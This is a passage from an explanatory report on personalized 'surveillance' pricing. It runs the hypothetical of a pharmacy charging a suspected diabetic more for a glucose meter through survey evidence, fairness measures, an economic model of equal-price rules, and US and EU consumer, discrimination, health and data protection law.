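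In November the researchers ran a second survey, which asked 1,202 people about fifteen specific practices, on a scale from 1 to 7. They calculated net acceptability by taking the percentage who answered 6 or 7 and subtracting the percentage who answered 1 or 2. These are eight of the fifteen:

| Practice | Net acceptability |
|---|---|
| Supermarket gives a discount to loyalty card holders | +32 |
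| Students get a discount | +27 |
| Market vendor asks less from people who look poor | −22 |
| Holiday cottages cost more in school holidays | −25 |
| Umbrellas cost more when it rains, with plenty in stock | −47 |
| Supermarket charges more in a street with very high rent | −48 |
| Airline raises the price when a flight is nearly full | −56 |
| Hotel site charges Apple users more | −75 |

The hotel site, the only example of online price discrimination, came last. But people also strongly disliked the airline's pricing, which has been normal for decades and needs no personal data, so an investigator can't treat public anger at a price as a sign that the seller personalized it.

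No single principle explains the ranking. People preferred practices described as discounts, yet they disapproved of a vendor charging the poor less, which is one of the best arguments for personalized pricing. Openness seems to make a practice more acceptable, but people liked loyalty cards best, even though the discounts can be personal and hard for others to see. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius also suggest that people resent being captive customers, like parents who can travel only in school holidays. Neither survey covered illness, but someone who has to buy test strips is captive in much the same way.

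Recent American opinion points in the same direction. The newspaper article *Is your store spying on you in order to change the price* cites a Groundwork Collaborative poll in which 76% of voters supported bans on surveillance pricing and 72% wanted discounts to be equal for all customers. The group campaigns on the issue, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

### Are differences in cost the only fair ones?

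A popular rule of thumb is that sellers may pass on differences in cost, including the risk that an insurer or lender takes on, but may not exploit differences in willingness to pay. A good reason for this is that if Paul costs four dollars more to supply than Ruth and pays the same price, somebody else has to cover the four dollars.

The rule is imprecise. With that extra four dollars of cost, Paul's price of 36 dollars and Ruth's of 30 are not discriminatory by Stigler's definition, because both include a 50 percent markup. But the pharmacy makes 12 dollars from Paul and only ten from Ruth. Cost justifies the whole six-dollar difference if fairness requires equal percentage markups, but only four dollars of it if fairness requires equal profits in dollars.

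The rule that price differences should reflect costs also doesn't match what people accept. The Dutch respondents disliked a supermarket charging more where its rent was higher, which is a cost difference, but liked student discounts, which are based on willingness to pay. The law also forbids some cost-based prices. Kallus and Zhou mention the European case that stopped insurers from using a customer's sex to set premiums, and the Affordable Care Act bars the use of illness to set premiums in some health insurance, though both sex and illness can help predict claims.

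Cost is more useful as evidence. A seller accused of exploiting an illness can defend itself with figures showing a matching difference in cost, and an investigator should ask for them.

### Fairness measures that conflict

Suppose a shop charges 15 dollars for a box of test strips in area X and 20 dollars in area Y. In group A, 30% of people live in Y, and in group B, 60% do. Neighbours pay the same price whichever group they belong to. But the average price for each group is

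- group A: 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 20 = 16.50 dollars
- group B: 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 20 = 18.00 dollars.

Kallus and Zhou define conditional price parity as equal prices for people with the same characteristics, and marginal price parity as equal average prices for the two groups. The shop's prices meet the first condition but not the second. If x and y are the prices in the two areas, the gap between the group averages is (0.4x + 0.6y) − (0.7x + 0.3y) = 0.3(y − x), which is zero only when the two areas have the same price. A price of 17 dollars everywhere would lower group B's average by a dollar and raise group A's by 50 cents, but the 40% of group B who live in X would pay two dollars more.

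The shop could instead take $1.50 off for everyone in group B. The averages would then match, but neighbours would pay different prices, and the shop would have to know who belongs to which group. Kallus and Zhou show, under simplifying assumptions about demand, that equalising average prices costs a seller more revenue if it may not use group membership to set prices. A rule against using a trait in pricing can therefore make it harder to equalise prices across that trait.

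Kallus and Zhou note that the Princeton Review, a test-preparation company, set its prices by postcode, which led to higher prices for Asian customers.

Another measure is access, the share of each group that buys. Say each group has 200 people, and half of those offered $15 buy the strips but only a quarter of those offered $20 do. Then 85 people in group A buy and 70 in group B. Buyers in group A paid $15.88 on average and those in group B paid $17.14, a gap of $1.26, while the gap in average prices offered was $1.50. Sales records understate the difference because they leave out the people who didn't buy because of the higher price, so an investigator should ask for the prices shown as well as the prices paid.

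Kallus and Zhou suggest choosing the measure to suit the market. They think conditional parity fits insurance and lending, where costs differ between customers, marginal parity fits ordinary consumer goods, and access is relevant in every market. For test strips, this approach would compare the average prices offered to people with and without diabetes, and how many in each group bought.

### How a seller would respond to an equal-price rule

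Suppose a law required the pharmacy to offer both groups the same range of prices in the same proportions. The pharmacy might still be able to exploit a customer's illness. In *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing*, Strack and Yang (2025) study how a seller would maximize profit under such a rule. Their seller has no competitors and knows what each customer would pay, and the rule applies among customers who cost the same to serve. They prove that the seller's best strategy is equivalent to pairing each customer in one group with a customer in the other and charging both the same price.

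A small invented example shows why this leaves the seller so much room. Four customers want a meter that costs 20 dollars to supply:

| Customer | Most they would pay | Price offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | $22 | $90 | Does not buy |
| Healthy | $45 | $45 | Buys, keeps nothing |
| Ill | $50 | $45 | Buys, keeps $5 |
| Ill | $90 | $90 | Buys, keeps nothing |

The pharmacy obeys the rule because it quotes each group one price of 45 dollars and one of 90. It quotes 90 dollars to the ill customer who would pay that much and to a healthy customer who would have brought in hardly any profit. The healthy customer leaves, which costs the pharmacy at most two dollars. The pharmacy's total profit is 120 dollars, compared with 127 without the rule. The best single price, 45 dollars, would earn it only 75 dollars and leave customers with a surplus of 50 dollars instead of five.

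Strack and Yang's general result follows the same pattern. Customers who would pay the most lose all their surplus, some of those in the middle keep part of theirs, and those who would pay the least can't afford to buy. The seller always keeps more than half of the total gains from trade. In one of their examples it keeps at least 95%, compared with less than 40% under a single price. The result is similar when the seller has only a rough idea of what people will pay.

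The rule still helps some customers, because under unrestricted personalized pricing this all-knowing seller would leave them no surplus. Strack and Yang show that a group keeps more surplus when it is a smaller share of the market, because the seller tailors its prices to the larger group. If people with diabetes are a small minority, the rule could protect them fairly well on average, though not those willing to pay the most.

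A stricter rule would require the groups to buy equally often and at the same prices. The pharmacy in the example would then maximize its profit by offering each group one meter at 22 dollars and one at 45. Everyone would buy, and the pharmacy's profit would fall to 54 dollars. The two ill customers would together pay 73 dollars less than they were willing to, while the healthy customers would pay the most they were willing to. Strack and Yang prove that, in general, the stricter rule benefits the group with the higher willingness to pay and harms the other, compared with the rule on offered prices. It therefore helps a disadvantaged group that will pay more because it is ill and has few alternatives, but hurts one that will pay less because it is poor, even though the rule was meant to protect it.

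## Choosing a legal rule in the United States

No federal statute expressly forbids a shop to charge more to a customer it believes to be ill. An investigator who suspects the pharmacy has to bring the case under one of four kinds of law: statutes on personalized prices, general rules against deceptive or unfair practices, discrimination law, and health rules. Her choice determines how much she has to prove. The five claims were that (1) prices differ for the same product, (2) the difference follows the person, (3) personal data caused it, (4) the data did so by revealing the trait, and (5) this breaks a rule. The new statutes on personalized prices mostly don't require the fourth claim, which is the hardest to prove. Discrimination law usually does require it, but a customer like Paul may win more money under that law.

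### Statutes on personalized prices

New York's disclosure law, which took effect on 10 November 2025, has been in force the longest. The state's attorney general asked shoppers to report companies that ignored it, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Law Requiring Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Goes Into Effect* (2025). Sellers must put this notice beside a personalized price set by an algorithm: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". The statute, published in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349-A*, defines personal data as anything that someone could reasonably link to a specific consumer or device, so a shop that identifies a customer only by a cookie must still post the notice. The law exempts insurers, many financial institutions and certain discounts for existing subscribers. It also exempts ride services' use of location data to calculate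 fares from distance and time.

Only the attorney general can enforce the statute. She must first send a letter giving the seller time to fix the problem, and can then ask a court for an injunction and up to 1,000 dollars per violation. She doesn't have to show that anyone was harmed. For Paul's 36-dollar meter, she needs to prove only claim 3 and the missing notice. The statute applies to "dynamic pricing", which here means any pricing that "fluctuates dependent on conditions", so it would help to show that the price moved, in either direction.

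The National Retail Federation, a trade association, sued before the law took effect, arguing that the notice forces shops to make a misleading statement, in breach of the First Amendment. Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the case in October 2025, in an opinion reprinted in the federation's *NRF v. James Appellants brief and special appendix* (2026). American courts apply a lenient test to laws that make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell. They uphold such a law if it is reasonably related to a legitimate state interest and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome. Rakoff found that the required notice is always accurate, because the duty arises only once a shop has used an algorithm and personal data. He called the retailers' predictions of how customers would react "entirely speculative".

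On appeal, the National Retail Federation says it could produce consumer surveys if the court let it amend its complaint. It argues that ordinary people take "personal data" to mean confidential matters such as finances or medical history, while the statute covers much more. The retailers have a point that the notice tells people little, since Paul would read the same eleven words whether the pharmacy had used his postcode or a guess about diabetes. EPIC (2026), an American privacy group, filed a brief defending the law in the federal appeals court in New York in February 2026. The law was still in force that September.

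Maryland went further, but only for some sellers. According to *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, a guide to the state laws by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the Protection from Predatory Pricing Act took effect on 1 October 2026 and covers food shops of at least 15,000 square feet and services that deliver the same kind of food. These businesses may not use personal data to charge one consumer more for food that is exempt from the state's sales tax. Legislators dropped earlier wording that would also have protected a "group of consumers". A supermarket that charges the same higher price to 88 customers it has flagged as diabetic could therefore argue that it priced a group. The law has exceptions for loyalty programs, promotions, offers to keep customers from leaving, and differences in cost.

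A glucose meter isn't food, so those limits don't protect Paul. A separate clause of the act might, because it applies to any consumer good or service that a covered business sells. It covers data that identifies, directly or "by implication", a characteristic that Maryland or federal law protects from discrimination. The business may not use such data to sell to someone if the effect is to deny that person an advantage or privilege that others get. Disability is protected, and diabetes usually counts as a disability. Suppose a large Maryland supermarket with a pharmacy counter used Paul's sugar-free purchases to set the price of his meter. The state could argue that the purchases imply diabetes and that he was denied the advantage of the 30-dollar price.

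The wording "by implication" could make this much easier to prove than claim 4. The state would have to show that the data points to a protected trait and that the supermarket used the data to Paul's disadvantage, but it might not have to show that the data affected the price because it points to the trait. A court would have to decide how strong the implication must be. Buying sugar-free food is weak evidence of diabetes, and if weak evidence were enough, almost any shopping history would imply something protected. Greenberg Traurig describes the exceptions for loyalty programs and promotions as part of the act's limits on food prices, so a supermarket might not be able to rely on them here. The attorney general's Consumer Protection Division must give a business 45 days to correct a violation, and customers can't sue under the act.

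From 1 July 2027, Connecticut law will generally ban retail sellers and delivery services from setting a customized price for a person or group based even partly on personal data collected through technology. Other businesses that do this online will have to post a notice that the price "WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA", unless the price is discounted or a genuine market price. Paul's pharmacy would fall under the ban, but there are broad exceptions for loyalty programs, specified discounts, offers to win or keep customers, and justifiable differences in cost. The governor signed three bills on the subject between 27 May and 4 June 2026, so an investigator should work from the last, Public Act 26-130, and check its enforcement provisions.

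New Jersey's ban starts on 1 August 2027 and covers groceries, which the act defines to include cleaning products, pet food, and health and beauty products. The state would have to persuade a court that a glucose meter is a health product, but sugar-free food would clearly be covered. The ban applies if personal data affects a price "in whole or in part" and the prices vary between people or groups, so nobody has to work out how much of the six dollars came from the data. Discounts are allowed if the seller publishes who qualifies and gives them to everyone who does. The attorney general can sue for customers' losses. A violation also counts as consumer fraud under state law, which may bring triple damages.

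New York's legislature passed a much stricter bill, the One Fair Price Act, in June 2026. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it as of 13 November. Some coverage already treats it as law, including IBTimes UK's *New York Just Banned Shops From Charging You More* (2026), although that article also says she has until the end of the year to act. New York governors can sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it, so the final wording may change. The act would take effect 180 days after becoming law and replace the disclosure rule.

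The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) would bar sellers from using an algorithm and personal data to offer different customers different prices for the same thing. It would also bar them from collecting personal data for that purpose, so an internal plan to do so might be enough for a case even if nobody had recorded two prices. The attorney general could sue without first giving the seller time to correct the violation. Courts could order refunds and fine a seller as much as $5,000 the first time it breaks the law, with a maximum of $20,000 for every later breach. The text exempts insurers and pricing based on creditworthiness.

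In a statement published by the New York State Senate (2026), the bill's sponsor says it preserves ordinary loyalty and membership discounts, but the conditions are strict. Suppose the pharmacy lists the meter at 36 dollars for everyone and emails Ruth a six-dollar coupon. The coupon is lawful only if she earned it in one of the ways the bill allows, such as joining a loyalty program with published terms or having a certain purchase history with that pharmacy. The pharmacy could not combine her purchase history with a broker's data, and would have to give the coupon to everyone who met the published conditions. To exclude suspected diabetics, it would have to announce something like "not available to people who buy sugar-free food". Discounts for broad groups, such as veterans or pensioners, must depend on what customers say about themselves, not on what the seller infers.

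Cities are passing their own bans on surveillance pricing. Seattle's became law in October 2026. New York City's council passed one by 44 votes to 5 on 12 November, with fines of up to 1,000 dollars per violation. The bill still needed the mayor's signature when EPIC urged him to sign it in *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing*. Councillors cited a whistleblower who said that a ride company charged people more when their phone batteries were low. Battery level isn't a protected trait under discrimination law, but rules on the use of personal data can cover a case like this.

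### Deception and unfairness

Where no pricing statute applies, an investigator can turn to Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices by most sellers. The FTC's proposed policy statement of August 2026 explains how the agency would apply Section 5 to personalized prices. The commissioners approved the proposal 2–0, and the public had until 25 September to comment, according to DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026). Even if finalized, the statement wouldn't have the force of law, so any case would still rest on Section 5 itself.

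The FTC acknowledges that it can't ban personalized pricing in all circumstances, but it can challenge sellers that conceal it. A summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) sets out two arguments for doing so. The first is that concealment is deceptive. Shoppers expect a listed price to be the same for everybody, so a seller that charges people different prices misleads them about something that matters to their decision if it implies the price is uniform or says nothing.

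The second argument is unfairness. Under the statute, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury, customers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and the benefits don't outweigh the harm. The FTC says a higher price can be a substantial injury and that customers can't avoid what they don't know about. It also argues that sellers could provide any benefits of personalized pricing without hiding it. A seller might reply that some of the benefits depend on secrecy, because if customers knew which behaviour produced a discount, well-off customers would imitate it and the discount for poorer ones might disappear.

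The FTC's standard therefore requires more disclosure than New York's. The agency wants sellers to disclose that the price is personalized, "the basis for that personalization" and the types of data involved, as quoted in Baker McKenzie's *FTC proposes enforcement framework for personalized pricing* (2026). If the pharmacy posted only New York's notice beside Paul's 36-dollar price, it would comply with the state law but not meet the federal standard. It would also have to say something like "we estimate how much you will pay from your past purchases". It is less clear whether it would have to mention diabetes, which could depend on whether its software ever guessed that Paul has it.

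Several of the FTC's examples involve a guess about someone's circumstances. A grocer charges more for milk because data suggests there are children in the household, a hotel charges more to someone who seems to be travelling to a funeral, and a shop raises the price of security cameras for a customer whom court records identify as a crime victim. But the legal argument would be the same if the data revealed nothing private. To win, the agency needs evidence that the price was personalized (claims 1 to 3), that customers would have expected everyone to pay the same price, and that the seller didn't tell them otherwise. Proof of the inferred trait would mostly make the injury look worse.

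The theory depends on what shoppers expect, and that may change. As more people believe that online prices are personal, sellers will find it easier to argue that nobody was misled. The theory already excludes insurance, credit and ride fares that rise with demand.

Only the FTC can sue under Section 5. It usually can't collect a penalty for a first violation, and since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* it has found it harder to get customers' money back. But every state can enforce its own consumer protection law, and many let customers sue as well. In 2022, as Smalley recounts, Target paid five million dollars to settle a lawsuit that several California district attorneys had brought without needing a statute on surveillance pricing. They accused it of showing customers lower prices in the car park than inside the shop.

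### Discrimination law

Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on public accommodations, bans only some price discrimination based on protected traits. It covers race, colour, religion and national origin, but not sex, age or disability. It applies to hotels, restaurants, petrol stations and places of entertainment, but not to most shops. A retailer that charged women more for the same product would not violate Title II.

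Section 1981, a civil rights law dating from 1866, fills part of the gap. It gives everyone the same right as white citizens to make contracts on the same terms, and this includes buying a meter. Victims can sue any private seller for damages. But the law covers only intentional discrimination by race, which courts read to include ancestry and ethnic background. In *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020), the Supreme Court added that a plaintiff must show that the outcome would have been different but for race. In a pricing case, that is close to proving what price the plaintiff would have been offered if they were of another race. The Princeton Review's postcode pricing, which cost Asian customers more, probably would not violate Section 1981 unless the company had chosen the postcodes because of their residents' race.

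The relevant federal law for Paul is the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA). Title III requires businesses open to the public, including pharmacies and grocery shops, to offer people with disabilities "full and equal enjoyment" of their goods and services. Under Justice Department regulations, diabetes will almost always qualify as a disability. The act also protects people whom a business wrongly regards as disabled, so even if Paul is healthy and was shopping for his mother, he could argue that the pharmacy charged him more because it thought he had a disability.

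Three difficulties remain. First, some courts read Title III as a law about access to a business, and the pharmacy would say that Paul had full access and just paid more. He could answer that a higher price for an identical meter isn't equal enjoyment. Second, courts disagree on whether Title III covers a website without a physical shop. Third, a private plaintiff can win only legal costs and an order to stop the discrimination. The Justice Department can seek damages and penalties in cases that are of general importance or involve a pattern of discrimination.

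The type of discrimination claim depends largely on which software the pharmacy chose. If it bought a "Diabetes Interest" label and told the system to add six dollars, that is disparate treatment, which means treating someone differently because of a protected trait. Deliberately using sugar-free food as a proxy for diabetes would probably be disparate treatment too. In *McWright v. Alexander* (1992), a federal appeals court explained that an employer can't escape an age discrimination law by using grey hair as a proxy for age. If the pharmacy instead used a response score and never thought about diabetes, its prices might still have a disparate impact, meaning that a neutral rule burdens a protected group more without sufficient justification. Most of the discrimination law that covers retail prices doesn't prohibit disparate impact, although the ADA does prohibit criteria that "have the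 effect of discriminating" on the basis of disability.

Federal agencies are also withdrawing from disparate impact. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, told them to give such cases the lowest priority and to review pending ones, including those under credit, housing and consumer protection law. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so customers and states can still bring these cases wherever a statute allows them. The order mainly removes the federal government as an ally. The change matters most in credit and housing, where disparate impact had been a standard theory:

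- The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in any part of a credit transaction by race, sex, age, marital status and some other traits, but not by disability. It would matter to Paul only if the pharmacy offered him a payment plan and priced it by one of those traits. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its rule under this act, so a lawyer has to check the current text.
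- The Fair Housing Act does cover disability, and bars discrimination in the terms of a sale or rental. In a 2015 case about Texas, the Supreme Court held that the act allows disparate-impact claims. A landlord whose software charged more to tenants it inferred were ill would face a much stronger law than the pharmacy does.

State law is often better for the customer. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act covers every kind of business and a long list of traits, including sex, race, disability and genetic information. It also protects people whom a business perceives as having one of these traits, even if they don't. California's definition of disability names diabetes. A successful plaintiff gets at least $4,000 per violation, so even a $6 overcharge is worth suing over.

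Courts have also applied Unruh to pricing. In *Koire v. Metro Car Wash* (1985), California's Supreme Court ruled against discounts for women, so a pharmacy could not defend itself by saying that it had only given Ruth a coupon. In *Candelore v. Tinder* (2018), a man challenged the dating app for charging users aged 30 and over $19.99 a month and younger users $9.99 or $14.99. Tinder said that younger people had less money and needed a lower price to subscribe. The Court of Appeal let the case proceed, holding that a generalization about older people's incomes could not justify charging them more. The ruling comes close to rejecting willingness to pay as a defence for pricing by a protected trait, although Tinder openly used its customers' ages and did not need to infer them.

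Plaintiffs suing under California's Unruh Act generally have to show intentional discrimination, unless the conduct also violates the ADA, which automatically counts as an Unruh violation. In *Harris v. Capital Growth Investors* (1991), the California Supreme Court refused to extend the act to economic status, so it doesn't cover charging a customer more because the seller guesses she is rich. New Jersey law is more useful against a response score, because the state's civil rights agency applies disparate impact to public accommodations under the Law Against Discrimination.

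### Health rules

American law limits pricing based on illness most strictly in health insurance, and these limits don't apply to shops. Under the Affordable Care Act, an insurer selling to individuals or small employers may vary premiums by only four factors: whether the plan covers one person or a family, where they live, their age and whether they use tobacco. It can charge the oldest adults at most three times as much as the youngest, and tobacco users at most 1.5 times as much as others. This rule is much easier to enforce than a ban on one kind of data. If two people match on the four factors but their premiums for the same plan differ, the insurer has broken the rule, and nobody needs to find out whether it used predicted medical costs. In employers' group plans, an insurer can't charge one employee more than a comparable colleague because of ill health, though it may charge a large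 employer more because its staff as a whole are sicker.

The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 stops health insurers from using genetic information to set premiums, and it counts a relative's illness as genetic information. If a health insurer deduced from Paul's basket that his mother has diabetes and raised his premium, it would probably break this law too. The act doesn't cover life insurers or retailers, so the pharmacy could use the same deduction to price a meter without breaking it.

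HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, doesn't protect shopping records held by an ordinary retailer or data broker, however much the company knows about someone's health. It applies to health insurers, firms that process medical claims, most doctors, hospitals and pharmacies, and the contractors who handle records for them. A supermarket with a pharmacy can designate the pharmacy as its health care business and keep the rest of the shop outside the law. The rules count selling an item on prescription as health care, but not selling food such as sugar-free biscuits.

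Whether HIPAA applies therefore depends on the source of the guess. If the pharmacy had used Paul's insulin prescription to raise the price of his meter, HIPAA would probably have required his written permission. If it had relied on his food purchases, HIPAA wouldn't apply. Even in the first case, the violation would be using the record without permission, whatever price he was charged. The federal health department and state attorneys general enforce HIPAA, and patients can't sue under it.

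Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination, including by disability, in health programs that receive federal funds. It may also apply to a pharmacy that takes money from Medicare or Medicaid, the public insurance programs. The rule would be easier to apply to a price at the prescription counter than to a meter sold on the same company's website.

Washington State's My Health My Data Act, which took effect for most businesses in March 2024, comes closest to regulating the inference itself. It covers ordinary businesses, and its definition of consumer health data includes health information derived from other data, such as "proxy, derivative, inferred, or emergent data". The state attorney general's guidance gives the example of a retailer that assigned shoppers a pregnancy prediction score based on what they bought. The score is health data even if the individual purchases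 are harmless. A business may collect or process such data only with the customer's consent or as needed to provide what the customer asked for. Paul's pharmacy didn't need to infer anything about his health to sell him a meter, so it needed his consent to do so.

If Paul lived in Washington, the state could take action over the unauthorized guess without comparing any prices. A flag reading "diabetes: likely" in the pharmacy's database, with no record of consent, would be most of the evidence the state needed. The act also lets customers sue under the state's consumer protection law, but they must show a loss of money or property. Paul would need to prove that the guess cost him some or all of the six dollars, so he would again have to prove the first four claims. A response score of 0.72 that predicts only whether he will buy may not be health data, since nobody used it to identify him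 as ill.

### Matching the rule to the evidence

The same 36-dollar price can support a strong case in one state and a weak one in another. If the pharmacy used a diabetes flag, the best law is Unruh for a Californian and My Health My Data for someone in Washington. Elsewhere the ADA may apply, but Paul could not recover damages under it. If the pharmacy used a response score, a rule about personal data is much more promising. Today that means New York's notice requirement or a deception case, and from July 2027 it will also include Connecticut's ban. If everyone saw 36 dollars and only some people got a coupon, the main question under the pricing statutes is whether their discount exceptions apply, while Unruh treats the coupon much like a price.

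An investigator who doesn't yet know what the software did can start with a rule that requires less proof and add a discrimination claim if the records support it. The table lists the claims each rule requires, except claim 5, which every case requires.

| Rule | What it forbids | Who may enforce it | Claims to show | Paul's glucose meter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York disclosure law (since November 2025) | Algorithmic price using personal data, without a notice | Attorney general | 3 | Covered |
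| New York One Fair Price Act (unsigned in mid-November 2026) | Different prices from personal data, outside listed discounts | Attorney general | 1, 2, 3 | Covered if it becomes law |
| Maryland, food prices (since October 2026) | Higher food price for one consumer from personal data | Attorney general, after 45 days to correct | 1, 2, 3 | Not covered, because it isn't food |
| Maryland, protected-trait data (since October 2026) | Using data that implies a protected trait to deny an advantage | Attorney general, after 45 days to correct | 1, 2, 3, and that the data implies the trait | Arguable, at a large food shop |
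| Connecticut (from July 2027) | Customized retail prices from personal data; online notice for other sellers | See Public Act 26-130 | 1, 2, 3 | Covered |
| New Jersey (from August 2027) | Grocery prices that vary with personal data | Attorney general; perhaps customers, for consumer fraud | 1, 2, 3 | Arguable, as a health product |
| FTC Act, Section 5 | Concealed personalized pricing, as deception or unfairness | FTC | 1, 2, 3, and customers' expectations | Covered if not properly disclosed |
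| Section 1981 | Intentional racial discrimination in contracts | Customers | 1 to 4, for race | Not covered |
| ADA, Title III | Unequal enjoyment of goods because of disability | Customers (order only); Justice Department | 1 to 4; perhaps only a discriminatory effect | Arguable |
| California's Unruh Act | Intentional discrimination by any business | Customers; state and local prosecutors | 1 to 4 | Covered if the pharmacy used a diabetes flag |
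| Credit and housing law | Discrimination in loans, sales and rentals | Customers; federal agencies | 1 to 4, or disparate impact where still available | Not covered |
| Affordable Care Act premium rules | Individual and small-group premiums outside four factors | State regulators; federal health department | 1, after matching the four factors | Not covered |
| Genetic information law | Health premiums based on genes or relatives' illnesses | Federal and state regulators | 1 to 4, for genetic information | Not covered |
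| HIPAA | Improper use of protected health records | Federal health department; state attorneys general | None about price | Only if the pharmacy used prescription records |
| Washington's My Health My Data Act | Collecting or inferring health data without consent or need | Attorney general; customers who lost money | That the seller inferred the trait; customers also need 1 to 4 | Covered if the pharmacy inferred diabetes |

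## Choosing a legal rule in Europe and China

Suppose the pharmacy is in the European Union, where Paul pays 36 euros for the meter and Ruth pays 30. EU law generally lets sellers set their own prices, including personalized ones. But the pharmacy used personal data at almost every step towards Paul's price, and EU law regulates that use even if the price is fair. An investigator who suspects that the price was based on a guess about diabetes will usually do best with data protection law. EU discrimination law is less useful here because it protects ill employees but not ill shoppers.

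### The duty to say that a price is personalized

Since May 2022 the Consumer Rights Directive has required online sellers to tell customers, before they buy, if the price "was personalised on the basis of automated decision-making". A directive is an EU law that each member state must write into its national law. As in New York, an investigator needs to prove that an automated system used personal data to set the price (claim 3) and that the seller didn't give the notice. The duty doesn't cover dynamic pricing that responds only to market demand, or sales in a physical shop.

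Like New York's, the notice gives customers very little information. The pharmacy might argue that it doesn't have to provide the notice for a glucose meter, because the directive excludes health care, which EU law defines to include medical devices that health professionals supply to patients. That argument is weaker for a meter that Paul ordered from a web page without any advice.

The little evidence on compliance is not encouraging. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius, writing before the duty took effect, knew of no website that told customers it personalized prices, although they thought data protection law already required this. They could not tell whether sellers were breaking the law or not personalizing. In March 2024 the European Commission announced that Tinder had agreed to tell users about its personalized discounts. Consumer authorities had found that Tinder used automated means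 to identify people who showed little interest in paying full price, and offered them discounts without saying that these were personalized. The marketplace Wish stopped personalizing prices in Europe in 2022 after the Dutch consumer authority intervened. Neither case required proof of an inferred trait, and both ended in commitments, so no court has used them to decide what counts as adequate notice.

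### Data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to almost anything a company does with information about an identifiable person, even if the company doesn't know the person's name. In an example from Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius, the GDPR applies to a shop that recognizes a new visitor by a tracking cookie and quietly takes 5% off to win him over.

Li (2025), in *Regulating Online Algorithmic Pricing*, thinks affinity-based pricing, which sets prices without identifying anyone, is likely to escape the GDPR because the data may count as anonymous. The pharmacy could, for instance, charge more to every visitor who arrives from a page about diabetes and store nothing about them. An investigator should therefore look for a cookie, account or IP address that connects the price to Paul. Without one, the pharmacy would find it hard to use his months of sugar-free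 purchases.

Companies also need a legal basis for using personal data. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius consider the three that a shop could plausibly claim:

- A shop may use data that it needs to perform a contract. It needs Paul's address to deliver the meter, but it doesn't need his shopping history to sell him one.
- A shop may use data for its "legitimate interests" if the use is necessary and the customer's interests don't outweigh them. Data protection authorities have said that this can't usually justify price discrimination.
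- A shop may ask for consent, which has to be specific, informed and freely given.

They conclude that only consent is enough, and that few customers would knowingly give it. No EU court has confirmed that personalized pricing requires consent. In a 2024 case about a Dutch tennis association, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, accepted that a purely commercial interest can be legitimate. The pharmacy could rely on that ruling, but it would still have to show that personalizing the price was necessary and that Paul's interests didn't outweigh its own.

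#### When a guess counts as health data

The pharmacy's legal position is much worse if it used health data, which the GDPR generally forbids companies to process without explicit consent. Two rulings of the Court of Justice suggest that even a guess about someone's health counts as health data.

The first, C-184/20 (2022), concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required officials to publish details including the name of a spouse or partner. A name isn't sensitive in itself, but readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation from it. The Court held that data that can reveal a sensitive trait indirectly, by comparison or deduction, gets the same protection as data that reveals it directly.

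In C-21/23 (2024), a competitor sued a German pharmacist for selling medicines through Amazon without asking customers for explicit consent to use their order details. The Court held that these details were health data, even though the medicines needed no prescription, because the buyer was probably the person who would take them. Paul could therefore rely on this protection for an order of test strips even if he bought them for his mother. The Court also allowed EU countries to let competitors sue over such breaches, so a rival pharmacy might bring a case when nobody else has the time or money.

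By this reasoning, a database entry that reads "diabetes: likely" is health data, and an earlier ruling against Meta suggests that this holds even if the entry is wrong. The sugar-free purchases are harder to classify because people buy sugar-free biscuits for many reasons, whereas a medicine has a stated medical use. If every purchase that hints at an illness were health data, supermarkets would need explicit consent to keep ordinary sales records. The Court hasn't said which of these purchases count.

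A response score of 0.72 is harder still, because nobody reading it would learn that Paul is ill. An investigator could argue from C-184/20 that his illness can be deduced from the score and its inputs, and could support this by showing that they predict diabetes well.

To prove unlawful use of health data, she has to show the flag and the absence of explicit consent. She doesn't have to find a second price. Regulators can fine a company up to 20 million euros or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Paul can also sue for compensation, but to get the six euros back he has to prove that the flag raised his price.

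#### Is a price an automated decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or "similarly significant" effects on someone. To make such a decision, a company needs the person's explicit consent, a law that permits the decision, or a contract that makes it necessary. The company can't rely on the contract exception if the decision uses health data.

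In C-634/21 (2023), a lender refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision, but the Court held that the score was itself an automated decision, because the lender "draws strongly" on it. If the pharmacy rents its pricing software, the supplier's response score could similarly be a decision for which the supplier is directly responsible. The ruling also makes less serious Li's worry that companies could avoid Article 22 by adding a nominal human check, because a court that follows the ruling would ask how much the human relied on the score.

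It is harder to decide whether a price has a significant effect. Paying six euros more for a meter affects someone much less than losing a loan. Li notes that the GDPR doesn't define the term, and cites Benjamin Wong, whose 2021 article takes what its title calls a "sceptical view" of applying Article 22 to personalized prices. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities say a personalized price could have a significant effect if it is so high that it effectively bars someone from a product. Paul's price probably doesn't meet that standard, since he bought the meter. Someone who went without test strips because of the price, or who faced a much higher health insurance premium, would have a better case.

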